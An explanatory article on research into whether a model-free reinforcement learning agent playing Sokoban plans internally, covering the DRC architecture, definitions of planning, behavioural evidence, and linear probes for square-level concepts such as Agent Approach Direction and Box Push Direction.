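# Testing whether reinforcement learning agents plan: concept probes, plan tracing and causal interventions

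## What are the agent, the game and the tools involved?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Some agents trained this way solve puzzles that seem to require planning, although nobody gave them a planning procedure. For example, a neural network might receive the layout of a small warehouse, with four boxes to push onto four marked squares, and solve the puzzle in forty moves without a wrong push. An onlooker may not be able to tell whether the network worked out a route for each box before moving and rejected routes that would fail, or whether it learned a large stock of reactions to familiar patterns over millions of practice moves, such as stepping left when a box and a wall are in certain positions.

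In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined one such network's activations to try to determine whether it plans. Activations are the numbers the network computes between receiving the board and choosing a move. A plain-language summary of the work, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, gives complex learned heuristics and internal planning as the two possible explanations for the network's behavior. Planning here means choosing an action by forming, at the moment of decision, possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their predicted consequences.

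### Reinforcement learning with and without a model

An agent and its environment interact in time steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which is a single number. Training aims to raise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G(t) = R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ is at most 1. The Sokoban agent described below uses γ = 0.97, so a reward of 10 received forty steps from now adds about 3 to its current return.

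The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed. Its value function estimates the return it can expect if it keeps following that policy. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) uses an actor-critic method in which one network produces both. The training algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the value estimate made beforehand. It makes the action more probable in that situation if the return was higher than the estimate, and less probable if it was lower. It also moves the value estimate towards the returns the agent obtains.

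A value estimate predicts the sum of future rewards, but not what the environment will look like after a given action. A world model predicts those changes, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it as the only optional element of a reinforcement learning system. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides model-based methods, which have a world model, into two stages. The algorithm first estimates from data how the environment responds to actions and what rewards it gives, then runs a planning procedure on that estimate. Model-free methods skip the first stage and learn the policy and values directly.

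MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the usual example of a model-based agent. DeepMind (2020) reported that it mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being told the rules. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the program turns the observation into a hidden state. From there, a learned model steps through imagined actions, predicting reward, policy and value at each step. A tree search then uses these predictions to compare lines of play. MuZero's designers wrote this search into the program, so there is no need to inspect its internals to find out whether it searches ahead.

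A model-free agent has no such search built in. But the label describes how people built and trained the agent and doesn't specify what the agent learned. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* counts an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full description of the environment would take. A network could meet that criterion and still contain something that performs some of the functions of a world model. Such a model would be implicit, having arisen in training, whereas MuZero's is explicit.

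### Sokoban

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s. The player moves around a walled grid one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if the square beyond has no wall or box. The player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner is stuck there permanently, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out.

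Other mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose one target is at the mouth of a corridor, and the player still has to walk down it to push a second box at the far end. Filling the near target first looks like progress, but that box then blocks the corridor, and the level is lost unless the box can be moved away again. Researchers often use Sokoban to study planning because of such traps, as in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020).

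*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Joseph Culberson, 1997) proves that solving Sokoban in general is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time. The proof shows how to lay out a level that imitates a computer with a finite memory tape, so that the level has a solution exactly when the computer accepts its input.

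The theorem concerns boards of any size, so it does not show that a particular small board is difficult. There are about 38 million ways to place four boxes and a player on an open 8×8 grid, and a conventional search program can work through them. A network without a search program has to deal with walls, boxes and targets that change from level to level, and it cannot store a finished answer for each layout.

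Bush and colleagues used an 8×8 board with four boxes and four targets. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. It receives a reward of −0.01 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off a target, and +10 for completing the level. In the corridor example, the agent earns 1 immediately if it makes the tempting push, but it can no longer earn the 10. An episode ends when all the boxes are on targets or when it passes a limit drawn at random between 115 and 120 steps.

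The agent receives the board in symbolic form. Each square is in one of seven states: wall, empty floor, box, agent, empty target, box on target, or agent on target. Seven numbers encode each square's state, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so an observation is an 8×8×7 block of numbers. Guez and colleagues gave their agents pixel images of 10×10 boards instead. Bush and colleagues also removed the ring of wall squares that earlier versions placed around the edge.

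### The DRC(3,3) agent

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an architecture that Guez and colleagues introduced. In the notation DRC(D,N), D is the number of recurrent layers and N is the number of ticks, or rounds of internal computation, before each move. Bush and colleagues' agent is a DRC(3,3), with three layers and three ticks per move.

An encoder first converts the observation into a grid the same size as the board, with 32 numbers at each square. It uses convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every square, here to the square and its eight neighbours. The encoding then goes to a stack of three ConvLSTM layers.

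An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that carries a memory forward and regulates it with gates, learned functions whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory as a grid and computes the gates by convolution. In simplified notation, with element-by-element multiplication, each layer calculates

g_new = forget · g_old + input · candidate

h = output · tanh(g_new)

The forget gate controls how much of the old memory the layer keeps, the input gate controls how much new content is added, and the output gate controls how much of the result the layer outputs as h. Most of the experiments on this agent concern the memory g, which is the cell state.

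Each layer's cell state is an 8×8 grid with a vector of 32 activations at each position, or 2,048 numbers in total. A channel is one entry of that vector taken at every position. The grid lines up with the board, so each position corresponds to the square in the same row and column. This makes it easy for the network to store information about a square at the matching position but does not force it to, so whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

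Write i(t) for the encoded board at time step t, s(t,n) for the cell states and outputs of all three layers after tick n, and f for one pass through the stack. The update is then

s(t,0) = s(t−1)

s(t,n) = f(i(t), s(t,n−1)), for n = 1, 2, 3

s(t) = s(t,3)

At each move, the network starts from the state left by the previous move and runs the same computation three times, once per tick, on the same encoded board. The resulting state carries over to the next move. The three layers have different weights, but each layer reuses its own weights at every tick. Because the encoded board stays fixed during the three ticks, any change in the state between ticks comes from the network's own processing. The state also persists across moves, so the network can continue a computation that it began at an earlier move.

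Extra connections speed up the flow of information through the network. Every layer receives the encoded board directly, as well as the output of the layer below, and the bottom layer also receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. A convolution over neighbouring squares carries information only one square per layer, or three squares per tick. To carry it further, a mechanism called pool-and-inject takes each channel's average and maximum over the entire grid, passes these 64 numbers through a learned linear map, and feeds the result back to the layer at the next tick as a full-sized grid. Guez and colleagues found that such additions improved performance slightly but were not crucial.

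After the third tick, the network combines the top layer's output with the encoded board and compresses them into a single vector. Two small output stages, called heads, take this vector as input. The policy head gives each of the five actions a score, and these scores determine the action probabilities. The value head estimates the return.

Guez and colleagues deliberately left planning algorithms out of this design, whereas earlier model-free agents meant for planning often had networks structured like one, such as a search tree. The design still suits the game because its memory is grid-shaped and it repeats local computations. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* also took advantage of this fit, using a DRC(3,1) as the learned dynamics model of a MuZero-style agent playing Sokoban. In Guez and colleagues' work, the network is the whole agent, which has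 no explicit world model.

Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million transitions, or steps in the environment. The levels came from Boxoban, a public collection that Guez and colleagues generated by computer. Its "unfiltered" training set contains 900,000 levels. Boxoban also has a medium set, made up of levels that a small DRC(1,1) agent failed to solve in ten attempts, and a hard set, made up of medium-type levels that a DRC(3,3) agent failed to solve in ten attempts. During training, Bush and colleagues' agent chose its moves at random according to the policy's probabilities. After training, it always took the move with the highest score.

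The trained agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the unfiltered test set. Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) reached 99% on its own version of the task after a billion steps. The agent can't have solved new levels by memorising whole solutions, but a sufficiently rich set of general reactions could also work on them. The reward did not specify which routes to take.

This research also uses a second DRC(3,3), which has the same architecture as the first but different weights. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes its training on 10×10 boards. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) later traced its planned moves to particular channels. Because the weights differ, a finding about a numbered channel in one network may not hold for the channel with the same number in the other.

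### Concepts, probes and interventions

A researcher looking for a plan in thousands of activations needs to define precisely what to look for. Bush and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a class to an input or to part of it. For example, "number of empty targets" assigns ONE, TWO, THREE or FOUR to a board with at least one target still to fill. The concepts that matter for planning classify a single square by what will happen there, for instance by the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square.

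The correct class is then a function of the current board, the square, the boards seen earlier in the episode and the agent's weights. The weights matter because two agents with different training may treat the same position differently. In practice, the researcher lets the agent finish the episode and assigns the classes afterwards.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to recover the class from the network's activations. For each class k it has a weight vector w_k, and it computes a score, the logit:

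logit_k = w_k · g

Here g is the vector of activations at one position of the cell state, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. With only three channels, activations of (2, 0, 1) and weights of (1, −1, 0.5) would give a logit of 2.5. The probe predicts the class with the largest logit. Training on recorded examples adjusts only the probe's weights, not the agent's. On this agent, such probes do far better than probes that receive only the raw board. This shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but the agent might not use it.

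An intervention addresses that gap. It is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights, made to observe the effect on behaviour. The probe itself supplies a candidate for the change, since its weight vector for a class, the concept vector, has as many entries as the activations it reads. The experimenter can therefore add it to them:

g′ = g + w_k

Adding w_k raises the probe's logit for class k by w_k · w_k, the vector's squared length, which is always positive. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will move differently, so the experiment tests whether it does.

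Bush and colleagues combined these tools in three steps. They first chose concepts that a planner in Sokoban would need and used probes to test whether the agent represents them. They then applied the probes to the whole board at each tick to see whether the predictions develop into connected routes and whether the agent revises routes that would fail. Finally, they added concept vectors to the cell state and checked whether the agent carried out the altered plan.

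## What would count as planning, and why is behaviour not enough to show it?

Bush and colleagues treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. On their definition, an agent plans if it meets three conditions when it makes a decision:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence which action it takes.

An agent that chooses a move from the current board and represents nothing beyond that move fails the first condition. An agent that replays a memorised route has a sequence of actions but fails the second, because it never predicts where the route leads. A network would fail the third if one part worked out a good route but another part picked the moves without using it.

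The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision. It excludes background planning, in which an agent uses a model of the environment during training to improve its policy and then acts without consulting the model.

### Other definitions of planning

In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* describes the usual mathematical form of this problem as finding a shortest path through a graph. In Sokoban, each node would be a complete arrangement of player and boxes, each edge a move, and the goal any node with every box on a target. A program that solves this problem forms sequences and evaluates them by checking whether they reach the goal, much as Bush and colleagues require.

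Neuroscientists can't assume that the brain has a separate component that serves as its world model, and their definitions of planning tend to be broader. In *Planning in the brain*, Mattar and Lengyel (2022) define planning as choosing an action or series of actions according to how desirable the outcomes are. This normally requires some form of look-ahead, since the desirable outcome may be far off. They find that brains represent future states in a way consistent with focused, serial planning to a limited depth, but they think there is too little data to show which algorithm the brain uses.

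In reinforcement learning, the usual definition of planning requires an agent to consult an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues sort planning agents by how much of the model and search people wrote by hand. AlphaZero uses handwritten game rules and a handwritten search procedure. Its successor, MuZero, learns the model but keeps the handwritten search. Thinker learns both the model and how to search with it. The DRC agent has no explicit model or search, so Bush and colleagues list it only as a potential example.

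If planning required an explicit model, the DRC agent would not count as a planner, however it chose its moves, because it was built without one. Without that requirement, experiments can test whether it plans. Guez and colleagues give another reason to doubt definitions that depend on a particular mechanism. A definition that requires explicit look-ahead might exclude a network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly, even though the network shows all the planner's foresight.

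The looser definition also has drawbacks. A researcher can give MuZero's model a list of actions and compare its predictions with what then happens. With an implicit model, the researcher first has to find where the network stores its predictions and in what form. The looser definition also makes it less clear what counts as predicting consequences. An ordinary value function predicts future reward without containing any sequence of actions, so every agent with a value function would count as a planner if the definition didn't also require the agent to form plans.

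Flexibility may also be lost. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* contrasts simulation with stored estimates of long-run reward, which can become wrong when goals or distant parts of the environment change. An agent with a general model can simulate outcomes for the new goal. An implicit model that arose while a network learned one game might work only for that game's goal. Bush and colleagues' definition does not distinguish such a model from a general one.

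*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also distinguishes having a plan from searching. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Under these definitions, a network that keeps repairing a single plan would have a plan without searching, although it could still meet Bush and colleagues' criteria for planning. In 2024, the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that their DRC(3,3) network does not search, because they found no representation of each plan's value. In their later study of the same network's weights, Taufeeque and colleagues did find competing routes active at the same time and parts of a model of what each move does.

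### What the behaviour shows

Guez and colleagues avoided the dispute over mechanisms by taking what they call a behaviourist approach. They reasoned that an agent that can plan should generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time, and they tested for all three.

They trained several kinds of network on Sokoban and measured the share of unseen, unfiltered levels that each one solved:

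| Network | Design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Plain convolutional network, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Built to simulate possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Memory without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Structured like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
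| VIN | Structured like a dynamic-programming algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The DRC agent learned fastest and solved the most levels, but the three networks designed around a planning procedure (I2A, ATreeC and VIN) all solved fewer than the plain CNN. Solve rate is therefore a poor guide to how much built-in planning structure a network has.

Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and a smaller DRC(1,1) on sets of 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 levels. With 10,000 training levels, the solve rate was lower on new levels than on training levels by 6.5 percentage points for the DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for the DRC(1,1). They also tested networks trained on levels with four boxes on boards of the same size with seven boxes. Performance fell by 3.5% for the DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for the DRC(1,1), compared with the 34% loss that I2A's developers had reported for their agent.

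To test the effect of extra thinking time, they forced the agent to begin each episode with up to ten actions that had no effect. During these steps, the network kept processing the same board. Five trained DRC networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, solved about 5% more of them with the extra steps. An LSTM without a grid-shaped memory did not improve.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* repeated this test on a DRC(3,3) trained for about two billion steps. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly with more than sixteen steps. (Taufeeque and colleagues later reported the same figure for showing the agent the first observation ten times.) The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto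 a target about four steps too early without them.

The same network also gained extra time by sometimes walking in a loop, returning to where it started without touching a box. It had no action for standing still, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps of an episode.

To test whether the cycles were just accidental wandering, they made the agent stand still instead. When they forced it to stand still for the first six steps, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In another experiment, they stopped the agent just before it began a cycle and held it still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 moves.

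They also trained new versions of the agent that could choose to stand still. As they lowered the penalty for standing still from 0.1 to 0.05, the agent did it more often, but the total number of steps it spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant. Most of the pacing therefore seems to give the agent time to compute. The plan that probes decode from the network also changes faster during cycles.

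Bush and colleagues' agent also benefits from thinking time. They built 200 levels around the corridor trap described earlier. The agent solved none of them when it moved at once, but it solved the vast majority when it had to stand still first.

### How learned heuristics could explain the same results

In this debate, a heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the board to a move, or to a score for a move, without working through a sequence of actions and their results. A network could learn a very large number of such rules, with exceptions and exceptions to the exceptions, and these might account for everything in the previous section.

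Generalisation to seven boxes is the easiest result to explain this way. The network shares its weights across squares, so a rule it has learned about one box applies to every box, and seven boxes don't necessarily require anything new. Fast learning could likewise come from a good fit between the network's grid-shaped memory and the board. The LSTM without a grid solved only 74% of levels after a billion steps, which shows that the fit matters whether or not the network plans.

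Gains from extra computation look more like planning, but a heuristic that takes time to compute can also produce them. Suppose a network computes which squares the player can reach by marking the player's square, then marking every free square next to a marked one, and repeating. If the marks spread three squares per tick, a twelve-square corridor takes four ticks to fill. A rule such as "don't make a push that cuts off an unmatched box" would work badly while this map was incomplete and better a few ticks later. The network would improve with extra computation, especially on levels with long distances, without comparing two courses of action.

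Pacing fits this account too. If the map is incomplete at the start of an episode, an agent that delays its first push will earn more reward on average, and training will reinforce the delay. The experiments with cycles show that the agent uses the extra computation, but not what it computes.

In the 2024 paper, the researchers also solved the levels with A*, a standard search algorithm, and counted the positions it examined. This count did not correlate with the number of thinking steps the network needed, so the network is unlikely to be doing something close to A*, though it could be using a different kind of search.

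Researchers who study animals have the same difficulty. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* notes that several strategies in the brain, including model-free learning and repeating past choices, can produce behaviour consistent with planning. One remedy is to use problems the subject has never seen. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* considers model-free strategies unlikely in its experiment because participants never saw the same map twice and such strategies would need a long learning phase. That argument is much weaker for a Sokoban network, which has had hundreds of millions of steps to learn rules for levels of the same kind.

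Another remedy is to record what happens inside the subject. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes a study in which people learned a loop of nine states and then judged the value of travelling part of the way round it. The experimenters first identified participants whose choices fitted a model-based strategy. They then used magnetic recordings of brain activity and found that these people stepped through the states one at a time, which their choices alone had not shown.

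### Two agents that make the same moves

The level below shows how a planner and a heuristic can behave identically. P is the player, 1 and 2 are boxes, A and B are targets, # is wall and a dot is floor.

```
#########
#...#####
#...#####
#.P1A.2B#
#...#####
#...#####
#########
```

If the player moves right, box 1 lands on target A and the player immediately earns a reward of 1. But the box also blocks the corridor, and the player can then only push it further in, against box 2, so the level can no longer be solved.

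The player can instead solve the level in 17 moves. It goes round box 1 and pushes it down, walks into the corridor and pushes box 2 onto B. It then comes back out and pushes box 1 back up and then onto A. With the rewards and discount factor of Bush and colleagues' agent, this route has a return of about 7.5, compared with about 0.7 for the immediate push if the episode then runs to a limit of 115 steps.

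A planner could consider the tempting push, predict that it would leave no way to get behind box 2, and take the longer route instead. A rule-based agent might have learned to move a box aside whenever a push would fill a one-square opening with an empty target beyond it. It could choose its other moves using ordinary rules for approaching boxes and lining them up with targets. Both agents would then make the same 17 moves.

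A second level can tell these two agents apart. This one has a passage that leads from the top of the room into the corridor behind target A:

```
#########
#.....###
#...#.###
#.P1A.2B#
#...#####
#...#####
#########
```

Now the tempting push is harmless, because the player can then walk round through the passage and push box 2 onto B, finishing in eight moves. A planner that looks far enough ahead will do this, while the rule-based agent will still move box 1 aside. But adding one clause to the rule, "unless another way leads past the opening", makes the two agents behave the same way again. A new level can always distinguish a planner from an agent with a particular set of rules, but it can't exclude every larger set, and a network that trains on 900,000 levels has many chances to learn the extra clauses.

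The two networks should process the first level differently. Before the planner makes its first move, its activations should represent later moves, such as the push of box 2 onto B. The push onto A might appear in the plan for a few ticks and then disappear. If an experimenter erased the walk through the corridor from the plan, the push onto A might become acceptable again. The rule-based network needs only a signal that a box is about to fill an opening with an empty target beyond it.

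Finding later moves in the activations would not be enough to show planning. An agent that follows fixed rules is predictable, so a classifier might infer its future moves from the features that trigger those rules. Showing that the represented moves affect behaviour would not be enough either, since a network could recognise a type of level, retrieve a complete stored route and follow it without ever evaluating it. That network would meet the first and third of Bush and colleagues' conditions but fail the second. Evidence of evaluation has to come from how a plan changes, for instance whether the network drops a route because the route would fail.

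### Planning as a matter of degree

Most practical planners contain heuristics, though the discussion so far has treated the two as alternatives. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* explains that a full tree search soon has too many possible futures to examine, so planning algorithms use heuristics to narrow them down. In Sokoban experiments by Guez and colleagues, an explicit planner, a tree search that used the policy of a small DRC(1,1) network as its heuristic, solved 94% of the hard levels in ten hours. A DRC(9,1), a network of the same family, solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes acting alone.

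People and machines can also plan part of the way and then rely on habit. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, call this "plan-until-habit". The agent simulates a limited number of steps and uses a learned value for whatever comes after. For a simulation of d steps, the estimated return of a sequence of actions is

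R(1) + γR(2) + … + γ^(d−1)R(d) + γ^d V

Here R(1) to R(d) are the predicted rewards and V is the learned value of the state the simulation reaches. If d is 0, the estimate is just the learned value. As d grows, the estimate depends more on predicted consequences and less on habit. In the first level above, an agent that looks 17 steps ahead can simulate the whole solution. An agent that looks one step ahead can still avoid the trap if V is accurate enough to give the blocked corridor a low value.

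Studies of human planning use this kind of scale. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* models people's choices as a mixture of planners that look one, two or three steps ahead. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* finds that people appear to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem.

Planning also varies in ways other than depth. An agent may compare many alternatives or repair a single plan, and it may predict the whole board or only the squares along a route. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes a form of planning without step-by-step search. The connections of a recurrent network encode the structure of a familiar environment, and the network's activity settles on a sequence of actions that fits the goal and the constraints. This is fast because the network evaluates many futures in parallel,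 but search adapts more easily to a new environment. A trained Sokoban network could work similarly. Its weights might hold simple knowledge of what a push does, as a heuristic would, and applying them repeatedly could combine that knowledge into a long route that no single rule contains.

Bush and colleagues' three conditions set a minimum for planning. Without a minimum, almost any agent could count as planning a little if planning were treated as a matter of degree. An agent with d = 0 that forms no sequence of actions does not plan, however good its learned values are. Agents that meet the conditions can still differ in how far ahead they look and in how much of their behaviour depends on planning. For example, a Sokoban agent might plan the routes of its boxes but rely on learned reactions for its own steps between pushes.

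## Which concepts would a planning agent need to represent?

Bush and colleagues guessed that a Sokoban agent would build its plan from predictions about single squares, such as "a box will leave this square to the left". They explained the network through the concepts it represents, an approach that comes from earlier research on image classifiers and chess programs.

### Concept activation vectors and AlphaZero

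An image classifier works with pixels, while people describe pictures with ideas such as "striped" or "curly". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to translate between the two. The user defines a concept such as "striped" by running pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and recording the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is at right angles to the boundary between them, and moving the activations along it makes them more like those of striped things.

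Kim and colleagues then measured whether such a move would change the network's answer:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for picture x, h is the score the network computes from them for a class such as "zebra", ∇h is the gradient of that score, and v is the concept vector. If S is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The share of zebra pictures with a positive S measures how much the concept matters for the class. Even a random collection of pictures produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times. They accepted a concept only if its share consistently differed from one half.

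In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach, using linear probes on a network that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They studied only the network, without AlphaZero's search program. The network takes a position and outputs move probabilities and an expected result. They defined each concept as a function from a position to a number, rather than by collecting examples. For example, the function for "bishop pair" gives 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise.

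Many such functions already exist for chess. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, contains handwritten formulas that score a position for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. McGrath and colleagues used these and wrote 116 more concepts. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained a separate probe for each concept at each of AlphaZero's 20 layers. They repeated this at successive points in training, from the random network at step 0 to the finished one at step 1,000,000. They also trained probes on the raw position. If those probes or the ones on the random network had done as well as the probes on the trained network, the results would not have been evidence of what AlphaZero had learned.

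For many concepts, the probes did poorly at every layer until about step 32,000. In later versions of the network, accuracy rose rapidly over the first ten or so layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues separately predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from the Stockfish scores. Material and space began to contribute by step 2,000, whereas king safety, threats and mobility began to contribute only after step 8,000, and their contributions grew substantially from step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between versions from steps 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 before he saw the other results, and also concluded that the network had learned the value of the pieces first and king safety later.

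One of the chess concepts, whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, comes close to planning. McGrath and colleagues consider its presence in the network arguable evidence of one-step planning. However, the correct answer depends only on the position and the rules of chess. A probe for this concept can show that the network represents the threat, but not how AlphaZero will respond.

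### Concepts that depend on the agent's behaviour

A plan concerns what the agent itself will do, so the concepts in it have to refer to the agent's future behaviour. Bush and colleagues call such concepts behaviour-dependent. Their simplest example is "a Sokoban board that will be solved within five moves". A board that is five moves from a solution belongs to this class only if the agent goes on to find that solution, so nobody can classify it from the board alone.

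For concepts about single squares, Bush and colleagues write the four inputs named earlier as a formal mapping:

C: S × G × H × Θ → {UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT, NEVER}

- S is the set of possible boards, and the input is the board at the current step.
- G is the set of 64 squares. The concept classifies one square at a time, so each board has 64 labels per concept.
- H is the set of possible histories, and the input is the sequence of boards the agent has seen earlier in the episode. History would make no difference to an agent without memory, since a Sokoban board hides nothing. The DRC agent's memory lets the past affect its choices. In the corridor levels described earlier, its success depended on whether it had stood still first, although the board and the weights were the same either way.
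- Θ is the set of possible values for the network's weights. In the first trap level of the previous section, the square under box 1 has the label RIGHT for an agent that takes the tempting reward and DOWN for one that avoids the trap.

These inputs determine the label because Sokoban's moves are deterministic and the trained agent always takes its highest-scoring move. The slightly random limit on episode length is a minor exception. During training, the agent sampled its moves at random, so the same inputs could have led to different futures.

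This dependence means that collecting data takes more work than in chess. The bishop-pair function labels a position the same way for every version of AlphaZero, so one set of labelled positions can be used throughout training. Bush and colleagues had to run each version of their agent on new episodes and label what that version did.

Bush and colleagues argue that behaviour-dependent concepts are natural for a planning agent to learn because they implicitly contain predictions like those that MuZero's planner gets from its world model. However, the labels for these concepts record what the agent eventually does. If the agent considers a route and then drops it, a probe that correctly detects the route while the agent is considering it will be marked wrong.

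### Agent Approach Direction and Box Push Direction

Bush and colleagues chose two concepts, one for the agent's movements and one for their effect on the boxes.

Agent Approach Direction gives, for each square, the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto that square. If the agent won't step onto it before the episode ends, the class is NEVER.

For each square, Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. If the agent won't push a box off the square before the episode ends, the class is NEVER.

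In the first definition, LEFT means that the agent moves left, arriving from the square on the right. Bush and colleagues describe LEFT in one sentence as stepping on "from the left", but they use the direction of movement in their figure captions and intervention procedure.

The following level has two boxes, 1 and 2, and two targets, A and B. P is the player, # is wall and a dot is floor.

```
########
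#A1.P###
###.2.B#
########
```

Call the columns inside the outer wall a to f, the upper row 1 and the lower row 2. The player starts on d1, box 1 is on b1 and box 2 is on d2. The shortest solution takes six moves:

1. Left, to c1.
2. Left, to b1, which pushes box 1 from b1 onto target A.
3. Right, back to c1.
4. Down, to c2.
5. Right, to d2, which pushes box 2 from d2 to e2.
6. Right, to e2, which pushes box 2 from e2 onto target B.

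A program can produce the labels by starting with NEVER on every square and going through the moves from last to first. For each move, it writes the direction on the square the agent entered. If the move pushed a box, the program also writes the direction on that square in the second map. Each new entry replaces any existing one, so a square the agent enters twice keeps the direction of the earlier visit, which is the one the agent will make next.

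After the first two moves, the board looks like this, with * for the box on target A:

```
########
#*P..###
###.2.B#
########
```

The program now applies the same procedure to the four remaining moves. The table gives both sets of labels. All wall squares have the label NEVER throughout.

| Square | Agent Approach, start | Box Push, start | Agent Approach, after two moves | Box Push, after two moves |
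|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (target A) | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER |
| b1 | LEFT | LEFT | NEVER | NEVER |
| c1 | LEFT | NEVER | RIGHT | NEVER |
| d1 | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER |
| c2 | DOWN | NEVER | DOWN | NEVER |
| d2 | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| e2 | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| f2 (target B) | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER |

Square b1 changes to NEVER in both maps because the agent has pushed the box away and won't come back. Square c1 changes from LEFT to RIGHT because the agent has already visited it moving left and will next cross it on the way back. Square e2 has a Box Push Direction from the start, although no box is there yet. The label describes a later part of the solution, a push that can happen only after another push has brought the box there.

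The labels don't record the order of events. The player could also solve this level in eight moves by going down from c1, pushing box 2 onto B, walking back and pushing box 1 last. At the start, that solution gives every square the same two labels as the six-move solution. The labels show that the agent will go both left and down from c1, but not which it will do first. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that such a map usually won't make clear which planned path the agent will follow next. An agent that stored only these two concepts would have to decide the order some other way, perhaps as it went along.

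### Why the concepts describe single squares

An agent could instead store its plan as a list of moves, which for this level would be left, left, right, down, right, right. After every move, it would have to shift each item in the list forward one place. A map of squares needs less updating. In the example, two moves changed the labels on only two squares.

The map also suits the rules of the game. A move affects at most three squares in a row: the square the agent leaves, the square it enters and, if it pushes a box, the square beyond. So whether a planned push is possible depends largely on what will be on a few nearby squares. Because the DRC agent's memory has the same layout as the board and its convolutions use the same weights everywhere, anything it learned about continuing a box's route from one square to the next would work anywhere on the board.

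These reasons to expect square-level concepts in this agent don't apply to every network. Bush and colleagues warn that an agent whose layers have no spatial arrangement is unlikely to keep information about a location in one place. A probe for such an agent would have to take a whole layer as input.

One concept tracks the agent moving onto a square, and the other tracks a box moving off it. They are defined differently because, in a push, the agent enters the square that the box leaves. In move 5 of the example, the agent enters d2 and the box leaves it, so both concepts mark d2 with the same direction. If the definitions were reversed, the agent's exit would mark c2 and the box's arrival would mark e2, two squares apart. The network would then have to coordinate information at separate positions to represent a single push. Bush and colleagues also tested the reversed concepts, and probes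 decoded them somewhat less well.

### What happens if the guess is wrong?

The main weakness of this approach is that the experimenter has to think of the right concepts. If an agent planned by representing complete future boards, or by tracking how far each box still had to travel, probes for the two square-level concepts might fail, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't plan. The probes could also fail because the network stores the right concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. Failing to find the concepts is therefore weak evidence against planning, but finding them is informative even if the agent uses other concepts too.

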